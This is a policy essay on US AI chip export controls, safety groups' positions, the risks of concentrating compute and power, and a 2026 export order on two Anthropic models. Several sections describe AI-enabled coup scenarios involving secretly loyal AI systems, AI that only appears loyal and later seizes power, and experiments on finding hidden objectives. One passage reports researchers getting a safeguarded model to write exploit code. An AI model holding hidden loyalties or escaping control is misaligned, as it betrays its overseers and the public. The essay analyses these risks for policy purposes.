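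The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, works mainly on enforcement. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* called control of compute the most promising way to steer AI power towards the United States and its allies. It recommended strict import limits for any country, including allies, that failed to uphold American controls.

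Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked BIS to restrict the H20 after Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports*. It has since endorsed two bills to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from adversaries (Rocco, *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research non-profit, endorsed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored California's SB 53, is better known for its work on domestic rules.

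The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the campaign group PauseAI want limits on everyone. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* lists the familiar bottlenecks in the chip supply chain but proposes using them to enforce an international ban on superintelligence. Companies would need a licensing body's approval to use AI chips, and firmware would stop a chip after a set amount of work unless its owner had a licence.

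| Organisation | Limits on China's compute | Limits on American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter than now | Transparency rules and legal waiting periods, but no halt |
| IAPS | Better enforcement and location checks | Better security for models stored abroad |
| ARI | Fewer chips and chipmaking tools | Domestic rules, in separate campaigns |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Location checks on exported chips | Reporting duties and whistleblower protection |
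| MIRI | Same as for the United States | Ban on large training runs |
| PauseAI | Same as for the United States | Ban on superintelligence, licences to use AI chips |

### Using China's dependence as a reason to slow down

In a podcast episode written in early November 2026, 80,000 Hours gives the clearest safety case for controls on China alone, addressing people who think the United States cannot slow down because China would catch up.

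The episode argues that China is keeping up only with American help. By its estimate, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, and Chinese developers also distil American models. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, so China could not soon replace the American supply if it were cut off. If Washington closed these channels, American developers would have more time to make their systems safe before building stronger ones. The episode illustrates how open the channels were with the case of four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

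On these figures, the extra time would be limited. Losing two-thirds of its compute would set China back about five months, at 3.25 months per doubling. Ending distillation would restore the 13-month lag that 80,000 Hours attributes to compute alone, for a total of about 18 months. This estimate is probably too high, because American chips already in China would keep working. China's dependence is therefore a good argument against the claim that the United States cannot slow down at all, but it is not enough to justify a pause of several years.

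Soon after the episode, Washington restricted renting, the largest channel. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), the Shanghai investor Bob Chen says the new rule and American measures against distillation amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. But Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, so China's dependence is already only partial.

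80,000 Hours has also covered the dangers of American dominance. In an earlier episode on AI in China, a speaker warned that a Chinese leader who expected the United States to become permanently dominant might choose nuclear war.

### The language of rivalry

Some critics say safety organisations adopted the language of US–China rivalry to gain influence. Their public statements have changed. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its Action Fund now argues for location checks on chips by citing an estimated 140,000 chips diverted to China in 2024, which it links to missile simulations and surveillance of Uyghurs. ARI's president, Brad Carson, described China as "dead set on outpacing the U.S." Anthropic told the Commerce Department that "America's AI dominance" depended on its compute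 advantage.

These arguments resemble those of conventional hawks. FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, warned in its *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) that smuggling, remote access and distillation would make the AI race much harder to win. A month earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had asked the government to close the same three channels. Anthropic cautioned that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but ended the paper by supporting people who want democracies to be "winning in 2028".

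The shift in language could be tactical, sincere or both. An organisation that needs votes in Congress will choose arguments that legislators already accept, and its staff may believe those arguments too. Many people who fear AI accidents also fear a powerful Chinese surveillance state. But even if the arguments are sincere, they have a drawback, because a senator who supports controls in order to beat China has no reason to support a slowdown once the United States is ahead. Some scholars add that describing AI development as a race can help to start one.

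### Where the withheld chips go

A more serious criticism is that the controls help American companies win without making AI safer. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, argues that any chip Nvidia sold to China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere. If Americans buy the chips that China cannot, the controls give more compute to the companies already at the frontier.

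ARI presented this as a benefit when it campaigned for the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to give American buyers priority. In MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, Carson says that if the country wants its laboratories "to develop the best AI", it should sell them the chips first. This is an argument for faster American progress, and a company that opposed all safety rules could make the same argument.

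Anthropic argues that close competition makes companies in both countries release models too quickly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In its preferred scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules. However, Anthropic does not describe American companies slowing down in that scenario. They are releasing much stronger models, and their lead is still growing.

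Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* also calls for domestic transparency standards, and Amodei has since proposed legal waiting periods. Only the waiting periods would directly delay American models. An organisation that campaigns for chip controls without any such limit is relying on companies to use their extra time and compute for safety, and the pauses of 2026 give only modest reason to expect that they will.

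### Shared funders and staff

The evidence for financial and personal ties is good. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In December 2023, Politico reported that the foundation had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND had helped prepare President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House.

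These reports were mainly about attention to catastrophic risk and connections with leading AI companies, not policy towards China. But the same career path now leads to work on chips. ChinaTalk recommended the Horizon fellowship to people who wanted to work on export controls in the notes to *EMERGENCY POD*, its August 2025 discussion of H20 sales.

IAPS has close links with government too. According to IAPS's *Compute Policy*, two members of its compute team came from BIS, its director had worked in the Senate and the White House, and its associate director had led AI policy at the British Treasury. Several former national security officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, signed ARI's letter on the GAIN AI Act.

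Such ties explain how safety organisations gained access to government, but they are weak evidence that security officials changed what the organisations believed. Donors who feared AI catastrophe may instead have influenced the government by paying to put like-minded people in it. Organisations with the same funder also disagree on policy. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI several million dollars up to 2020, and MIRI now wants a treaty that would end the American lead. Shared funding could still narrow the debate in Washington if organisations found it easier to raise money or hire former officials to work on controls than on a treaty.

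### Attacks from Nvidia and the White House

The best-known attacks on safety advocates come from people who want to sell China more chips. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed others alongside live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interest.

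Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia had a fair point that stories about baby bumps give a poor picture of how servers worth billions of dollars reach China. But later evidence, including Jensen Huang's own Senate testimony, supports Anthropic on the larger question of whether smuggling was serious.

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports that he had urged Republican senators to drop the bill a month earlier. According to Lawfare, he shared Huang's view that Chinese AI should run on American chips.

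In *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, Woodhouse finds it contradictory that Sacks opposed AI regulation because China was only months behind, yet supported chip sales that would help China catch up. Huang, by contrast, said in 2025 that he did not think it mattered which country got there first. Support for chip controls is a poor measure of hawkishness, since Sacks wanted both to beat China and to sell it chips.

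### The dispute within the movement

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Its members disagree about chip controls.

One critic argues that if superintelligence is near, the world urgently needs an international pause, and hostile measures in AI make one less likely. The critic thinks the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, but that the two governments have little trust in each other. In the critic's view, controls make sense only to someone confident that superintelligence built in a democracy would turn out well, and there are no good grounds for that confidence.

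The critic also objects to the controls if superintelligence is far away. Governments usually reserve severe trade restrictions for pariah states, such as those that wage aggressive war. If China faces similar restrictions without having waged such a war, it has less to lose by attacking a neighbour.

A participant who works on export control policy replies that the controls are leverage, which the United States should give up only as part of an agreement. The participant also considers them normal, since countries routinely refuse to sell rivals fighter jets and satellite parts. The critic answers that chips are more like oil or steel, which have military uses but are mostly civilian goods.

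Their main disagreement is about what happens if no agreement is available yet. The critic notes that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration intended to seek a pause, so leverage alone would not produce one. Relaxing the controls could rebuild some trust, much as prices partly recovered when Trump reversed some of his tariffs. The critic also doubts that China would accept permanent inferiority, and suggests that nuclear arms treaties became possible because the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The first agreement limiting strategic arms did come in 1972, when the two arsenals were closer in size than before, but one precedent is not enough to settle the question.

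Another member argued that the location of chip production matters little. If AI advances quickly, new factories will come too late, and if it advances slowly, the countries that use AI best will benefit most. Defenders of the controls replied that a tenfold advantage in compute would let the United States run ten times as many AI agents even if Chinese models were equally good. The member then conceded that export controls probably do matter, but remained doubtful about industrial policy for chip production.

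### Would they trade the controls for a limit?

Safety advocates and hawks may both support a chip ban today, but they should disagree if China offers a verified limit on AI that also binds the United States. Safety advocates should be willing to give up part of the American lead in exchange, while hawks would refuse because their goal is to keep that lead.

PauseAI and MIRI would accept such an exchange because they want an equal limit. MIRI would still deny chips to countries outside its proposed treaty, so an organisation can support export controls without being hawkish.

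Anthropic's position is less clear. *2028* treats a lead as necessary to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, and says safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It does not say which controls Anthropic would relax or what China would have to accept. Amodei's later proposals for narrow agreements would also keep the controls in place during talks. ARI described an H20 ban as leverage in the trade dispute. If Washington had used the ban to win trade concessions, it would have had less to offer China in exchange for a limit on AI.

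The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants other countries' help with both export controls and verification. The location checks it supports would help verify a mutual limit only if the United States accepted them too.

An organisation's stated willingness to make a deal is weak evidence about whether it is hawkish, because nobody is offering a deal and inspectors cannot yet verify one reliably. Better evidence is how large a lead it considers sufficient and which binding limits on American developers it supports in the meantime. Anthropic supports some such limits, but it has not said that a lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough for the United States to stop trying to get further ahead.

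## Does keeping compute in a few states concentrate power dangerously?

A growing American lead could itself become dangerous. A state with far better AI than any other might dominate the rest, and a few people inside it might use that AI to rule without anyone's consent. Export controls mainly increase the first risk, because they weaken foreign rivals but leave several American companies competing at home. Merging those companies into one project would also make it easier for a small group to seize power within the United States.

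### How a lead between states could become permanent

Countries have mostly grown at fairly steady percentage rates, so two that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human work, could change this. A country could spend its output on chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. The essay illustrates this with the equation

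Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose a bloc with 60 per cent of world output starts by growing at 3 per cent a year and everyone else at 2 per cent. The bloc's share rises to 69 per cent after 20 years, 86 per cent after 30 and 98 per cent after 33. The equation gives infinite output a few months later, so it is useful only for showing how a lead might compound.

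The United States produces about a quarter of world output. On its own it would lose a contest for economic dominance to a trading bloc of everyone else, but together with its allies it already produces more than half. Forethought takes seriously the objection that laggards can copy technology more cheaply than leaders can invent it. American companies would also want to sell AI services to German factories, which would put the new robots in Germany. Preventing this spread of technology would require a large, coordinated government effort. Forethought thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending today's chip controls. A policy that supporters defend as a way to gain time for safety could therefore also lead to permanent economic dominance. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

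*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces data for improving the AI and income for buying more hardware. Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, copying and slow investment eroded the lead, while in others a modest lead grew until the follower could no longer compete. AI that rapidly improves itself was enough to make a lead permanent, but it wasn't necessary.

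Sytsma finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. If Chinese leaders reason the same way, they will respond to controls early. Sytsma's model assumes AI can fully replace human labour and never escapes control, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely permanent dominance is.

Economic dominance could become military dominance if the leader used its AI to develop weapons that upset the present balance of power. The leader could also prevent other states from building advanced AI. A poorer state with nuclear weapons could still deter an invasion, unless the leader learned to destroy or intercept those weapons reliably. But even without being conquered, a state could lose most of its influence over trade, technology and international rules.

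Foreign governments have some reason to worry about American intentions. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and describes policies for "American AI dominance". These include exporting technology, which would spread AI more widely but leave buyers dependent on American suppliers.

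### How AI could remove the need for consent

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check once it surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. The paper identifies three risk factors.

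One danger is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one leader. In a crisis, an army might buy robot soldiers and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority if they conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A company's chief executive could tell its AI researchers to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to later ones. Eventually the armed forces might buy systems that appeared to serve the state but would obey the executive.

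The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI systems, each equivalent to a human worker, if AI used computation as efficiently as the brain. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation the brain performs. Whoever controlled these systems would need few human accomplices, so there would be few potential whistleblowers.

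One of their scenarios combines all three. In 2030 the US government merges frontier development into a single project. Its director replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build secret loyalties into later models. No outside body has good enough AI to detect this, and the military adopts the models. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House. In another scenario, a president hacks into the army's robots, and in another, a chief executive secretly manufactures drones when the government tries to break up his company.

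A plotter would need to control only part of the army. Davidson and colleagues cite coups that succeeded with 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana. Those states were fragile, whereas coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Replacing the soldiers with machines would remove that protection.

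The argument depends on AI far more capable than today's, and most of the military scenarios also require armies to deploy autonomous weapons widely. Some evidence about secret loyalties comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to hide an objective and asked other teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, but one that could only question the model did not. Inspectors can therefore catch at least today's simple hidden objectives if developers give them enough access.

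Having several developers helps because each has the skill to inspect the others' systems. An army can also buy from more than one of them, so that one supplier's hidden loyalties would not affect all its weapons. This protection may not last. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that AI software will make three years of progress, at the recent pace, within four months of AI fully taking over AI research. If so, a company only four months ahead might have no real rivals. Davidson and colleagues consider the risk serious even with several companies, but significantly higher with one.

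### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single merged project with several competing ones.

| Issue | In favour of one project | In favour of several |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | No Western rival to beat | Regulation could restrain the race, and companies also compete to look safe |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead | China might merge its own projects, and a project founded to beat China would find it hard to pause |
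| Concentration of power | Its charter could include checks and balances | Rivals can expose abuse, and competition makes companies sell good AI widely |
| Theft of models | Fewer systems to guard, with government protection | One project would attract earlier and more serious attacks, and the government could protect several |

Forethought considers the overall effect of merging AI companies into one project very unclear, but guesses that merging is probably harmful because it concentrates power. Competing companies have to sell their products to survive, whereas a merged project would share its AI only as long as its rules required it to, and it might ignore those rules once it was powerful enough.

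The comparison is a rough research note based on reasoning rather than a model or data. Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote it, also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so it is not independent support for that paper. They say they could be wrong if, among other things, China lacked the compute to respond to a merger. Successful export controls would therefore strengthen the safety case for merging American developers, and a government that had denied China compute might be tempted to remove the domestic competition that limits its own power.

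### Why few decision-makers help and harm

A slowdown requires everyone who could continue alone to hold back, whereas preventing abuse requires at least one party with comparable AI that is able and willing to resist. Suppose each independent holder of frontier AI has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a slowdown and, if one of them tried to seize power, each of the others would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping it.

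| Independent holders of frontier AI | Chance that all keep to a slowdown | Chance that nobody stops an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 81% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 6% |

The numbers are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is generous. Five American companies might well stop a rogue CEO, but they would be a weaker check on a president, because one government can give orders to all of them. Companies in five countries would be more independent, though a slowdown among them would be harder to enforce.

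The conflict is less severe if the holders have to act together. Suppose a training run needed the approval of five governments, each independently having a 50 per cent chance of refusing a reckless one. At least one would refuse 97 per cent of the time. Each added government makes restraint more likely, because any of them can stop the run. But any of them can also block useful work, and a veto over training does not control what someone does with a finished model.

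### Would several frontier states check one another?

Davidson and colleagues suggest supporting frontier AI and chip production in several countries. Foreign governments probably could not prevent an AI-enabled coup in Washington, but they could limit its consequences. Coup leaders would still face outside pressure if other states were as powerful as theirs, but if their state already dominated the others, they might rule the world and could use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

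Rivalry between states also makes coups more likely. An army that fears falling behind has a reason to deploy autonomous weapons before anyone has settled whom they should obey. Racing increases the risk of accidents, and that risk usually grows with the number of competitors. A state that expects to lose may resort to sabotage or war.

A balance of power would not necessarily protect ordinary people either. The American and Chinese governments could deter each other while each used AI to control its own population. They might also agree not to interfere in each other's affairs, which would make both regimes harder to remove.

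Frontier developers in Britain, France or Japan could provide some of the same protection with less hostility. They could inspect American systems and offer other countries an alternative supplier. Their main obstacle is money, not export controls. These countries rely on American military protection, so they might hesitate to oppose Washington when it mattered.

### Designs for sharing control

Several proposals try to keep the number of independent developers low without giving one government or company unchecked power.

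Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first project to build AGI could become, in effect, a world government, it is more desirable for a coalition of democracies to run it, with each country holding a fixed share of the votes. The arrangement would be temporary, and excluded countries would receive major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. Voting shares would prevent any country without a majority from deciding alone, provided the members could enforce the result. But the most powerful member might refuse to give up control when the arrangement was due to end, and excluded countries would have to trust promises they could not enforce.

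Forethought has also suggested limiting only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI's ability to do AI research, and leaving countries free to develop useful ones such as forecasting. This would give a joint project less power, but the author is not certain that developers can technically separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones.

Governments could enforce joint decisions through the chips. Belfield describes one system in which the chips for a frontier training run would start only after every party had approved the work with a cryptographic code. An ally could then withhold consent even if the chips were in the United States. Ansari's 2026 review found no prototype. The host government would also physically hold the chips, so the protection would have to withstand a state with years to tamper with them.

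O'Keefe's Chips for Peace would share the benefits of AI with states that accept its rules. In a model published by Coefficient Giving, developing countries adopt transformative AI a fixed number of years late, and rapid growth at the frontier turns that delay into a widening income gap. In the central scenario, their average income ends up at about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Prompt access could therefore be worth a great deal, but it does not give the recipients power over the supplier. A country whose economy depends on American AI would find it very hard to object to American conduct, so the problem of how to restrain the strongest member remains unsolved.

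Belfield would include allies in a joint project with private companies. He ranks this project against purely private and purely national ones on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

The allies in Belfield's partnership would have less power than the United States. He expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting them. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States has first access to the most advanced capabilities.

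Allies could credibly threaten to leave while the project still needed Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips. The threat would weaken once the project had enough chips and highly capable models. By then the partnership might also have absorbed the remaining private projects, leaving no outside developer with the expertise to inspect it.

Another approach separates control of the chips from the right to sell the models. Forethought suggests a central project limited to pretraining and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. The project could not charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on political influence.

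A related proposal in the same research note would require a leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as additional chips. If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gap is a lead of about 11 months. If progress were very rapid, the lead might be only weeks, but a few weeks could then be enough to gain a decisive advantage. The central project would also still have exclusive use of the strongest models, and each company that received weights would be another place from which they could be stolen.

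### Losing control to AI or to people

Forethought's authors put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. They acknowledge that someone who thinks it much higher could reasonably favour a single project. Let L be the probability that AI escapes human control if there are several projects, and S the probability that a person or small group uses AI to seize power. Suppose merging the projects multiplies L by a and S by b. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, merging reduces the total risk when

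(1 − a) × L > (b − 1) × S.

The table assumes that merging doubles the risk of a seizure of power. All the figures are illustrative.

| L and S with several projects | Effect of merging on L | Total risk, several projects | Total risk, one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 5% | Halves it | 13% | 14% |
| 40% and 5% | Halves it | 45% | 30% |
| 40% and 25% | Halves it | 65% | 70% |
| 40% and 5% | Cuts it by a tenth | 45% | 46% |

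Even with a high estimate of L, merging is justified only if the merged project would be much safer, as the last row shows. Forethought doubts that it would be, because China would probably speed up in response. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about centralisation.

Export controls without a merger would change both risks less. American companies would still race one another, so L would fall less, but they could also still expose one another's abuses. S would rise mainly because a group that seized power in Washington would face weaker rivals abroad.

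The two outcomes can also overlap. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only appeared loyal, and later lose power to them. Merging could then increase the risk of AI takeover that it was meant to reduce.

Some people would also reject the assumption that the outcomes are equally bad. Losing control of AI could kill everyone, while dictatorships have usually ended. That is a reason to give L more weight, though a weaker one if AI could keep a dictatorship in power indefinitely.

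## How much does the argument depend on politics in the United States?

Concentrating compute gives the US government more power over frontier AI than any other government, so the safety argument depends on how the US uses that power. Since 2023, the US has required developers to report large training runs, dropped that requirement, and forced one company to cut off foreign users overnight.

### How careful must the government be?

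Suppose the US government is careful with probability q, meaning that it makes developers slow down when tests go badly and does not turn AI against its own citizens or other countries. The table gives illustrative chances of a catastrophe, whether from an accident or an abuse of power.

| Frontier states | Careful US government | Careless US government |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | 5% | 40% |
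| Several | 15% | 25% |

A careless US government adds 35 percentage points to the risk if the United States is alone at the frontier, but 10 points if there are several frontier states. Concentration therefore makes the government's behaviour three and a half times as important.

The expected risk is 40 − 35q per cent with one frontier state and 25 − 10q per cent with several. The two are equal at q = 0.6. At q = 0.8, concentration is safer (12 per cent against 17), and at q = 0.4 it is more dangerous (26 per cent against 21). In general, concentration is safer when

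q > A ÷ (A + B),

where A is the risk it adds under a careless government (15 points here) and B is the risk it removes under a careful one (10 points). If a careless government alone at the frontier meant a 30 per cent risk instead of 40, A would be 5 and the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

The most important assumption is that other frontier states restrain a careless American government, which makes A positive. This is plausible for abuses of power, since a state with comparable AI can resist. It is much less plausible for accidents, because foreign rivals cannot make an American company test its models and may push it to hurry. If A is zero, concentration is never worse, but its benefit is only q × B. American politics can therefore reverse the argument for someone who mainly fears abuse, but for someone who mainly fears accidents it only affects the size of the benefit.

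The example also assumes that q is the same in both rows, but a government without serious rivals might relax and become more careful, or it might stop worrying about the consequences of its actions. The example treats the American companies as one developer and assumes that the controls work. With China close behind, the present situation is somewhere between the two rows.

### Federal policy since 2023

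President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for less regulation and faster construction of data centres. It also included security measures, such as government evaluations of frontier models and stricter enforcement of chip controls.

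The administration resumed pre-release testing on a voluntary basis in 2026. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the executive order of 2 June set up a 30-day review of new models' cyber capabilities. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump described this as a way for them to "self-police", according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

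Trump has been more consistent about international rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States would not allow "anything to control and stifle SI", his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, but also said the technology had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" a day earlier. Xi Jinping asked the United States and China to coordinate on AI security. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of their meeting describes Trump as also calling for cooperation, but mentions no agreed mechanism.

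Any estimate of q from this record should give a lot of weight to its instability. In three years, developers had a federal reporting duty, then no duty, then voluntary tests and a voluntary accord. The administration took a renewed interest in testing after the appearance of models that were good at hacking, so it does respond to evidence of danger. But it has mostly responded with arrangements that it or its successor can drop without asking Congress.

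### The order against foreign users

The main exception to the voluntary approach was a licence requirement for two Anthropic models, imposed ten days after the June executive order. Anthropic had released them on 9 June as versions of one model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case write code to exploit one. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, and the company switched both off for everyone.

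Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal basis as unprecedented. One of the two provisions the Commerce Department cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS the power to regulate remote use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

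On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence for Mythos, and Anthropic restored the model to a set of American organisations. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that by then the company had trained a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and substantial compute.

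Anthropic says that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept allies from using two American models because of a capability they could still get from Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, although government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

The White House also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

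This episode is evidence both for and against the safety argument. Officials acted within three days of a release, which shows that the government was concerned about dangerous capabilities. But they acted without a published standard and negotiated the terms for restoring access privately with one company.

### What the order meant for allies

Before the order, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. (Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* puts the number at around 50.) Many were using it to look for flaws in energy, water and health systems. The countries included Japan and South Korea, which the order did not exempt even though their companies supply equipment and memory for American AI chips. It did not exempt Britain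 either, although Britain's AI Security Institute had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards.

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a few days later. They discussed a scheme to give trusted countries or companies access to advanced American models, but the summit ended without an agreement. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that President Macron argued the United States would hurt its own companies, because nobody would buy American AI that could disappear at any moment.

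The immediate damage was probably small, because the models were only days old and few organisations can have depended on them. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings, but they expect the exposure to grow as AI becomes more important to defence. An 18-day suspension would be far more serious for a hospital or power company that relied on one model to repair flaws as attackers found them.

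European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint European effort on models and chips, like the one that created Airbus. Paul Röttger of Oxford thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos. He proposed that Europe secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by threats over trade.

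Europe's choice of AI supplier affects the case for concentration. If European governments financed a successful developer of their own, there would be another frontier state. If European companies switched to Chinese open-weight models instead, Chinese developers would gain users and influence. Contracts with American companies would keep compute where it is, but they offer Europeans little protection when the US government forbids those companies to fulfil them.

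Graylin and Rosenwasser think the switch to Chinese models has begun. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that anyone anywhere could run it. Zhipu may have timed its announcement to follow the order, but it must have trained the model months earlier. The order gave foreign customers another reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, but the trend had already started. Since late 2024, these models had been gaining users on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models.

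### Can a developer refuse its own government?

The Commerce Department objected to a gap in Anthropic's safeguards, but three months earlier the Defense Department had punished the company for refusing to remove restrictions.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer on the Pentagon's classified networks. It refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use". According to DW, Dario Amodei replied that mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values" and that AI was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons without a human in charge. Anthropic later wrote that operational decisions belonged to the military and that it had never sought a role in them.

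On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from federal systems. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in military work. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic was apparently the first American company to receive this label.

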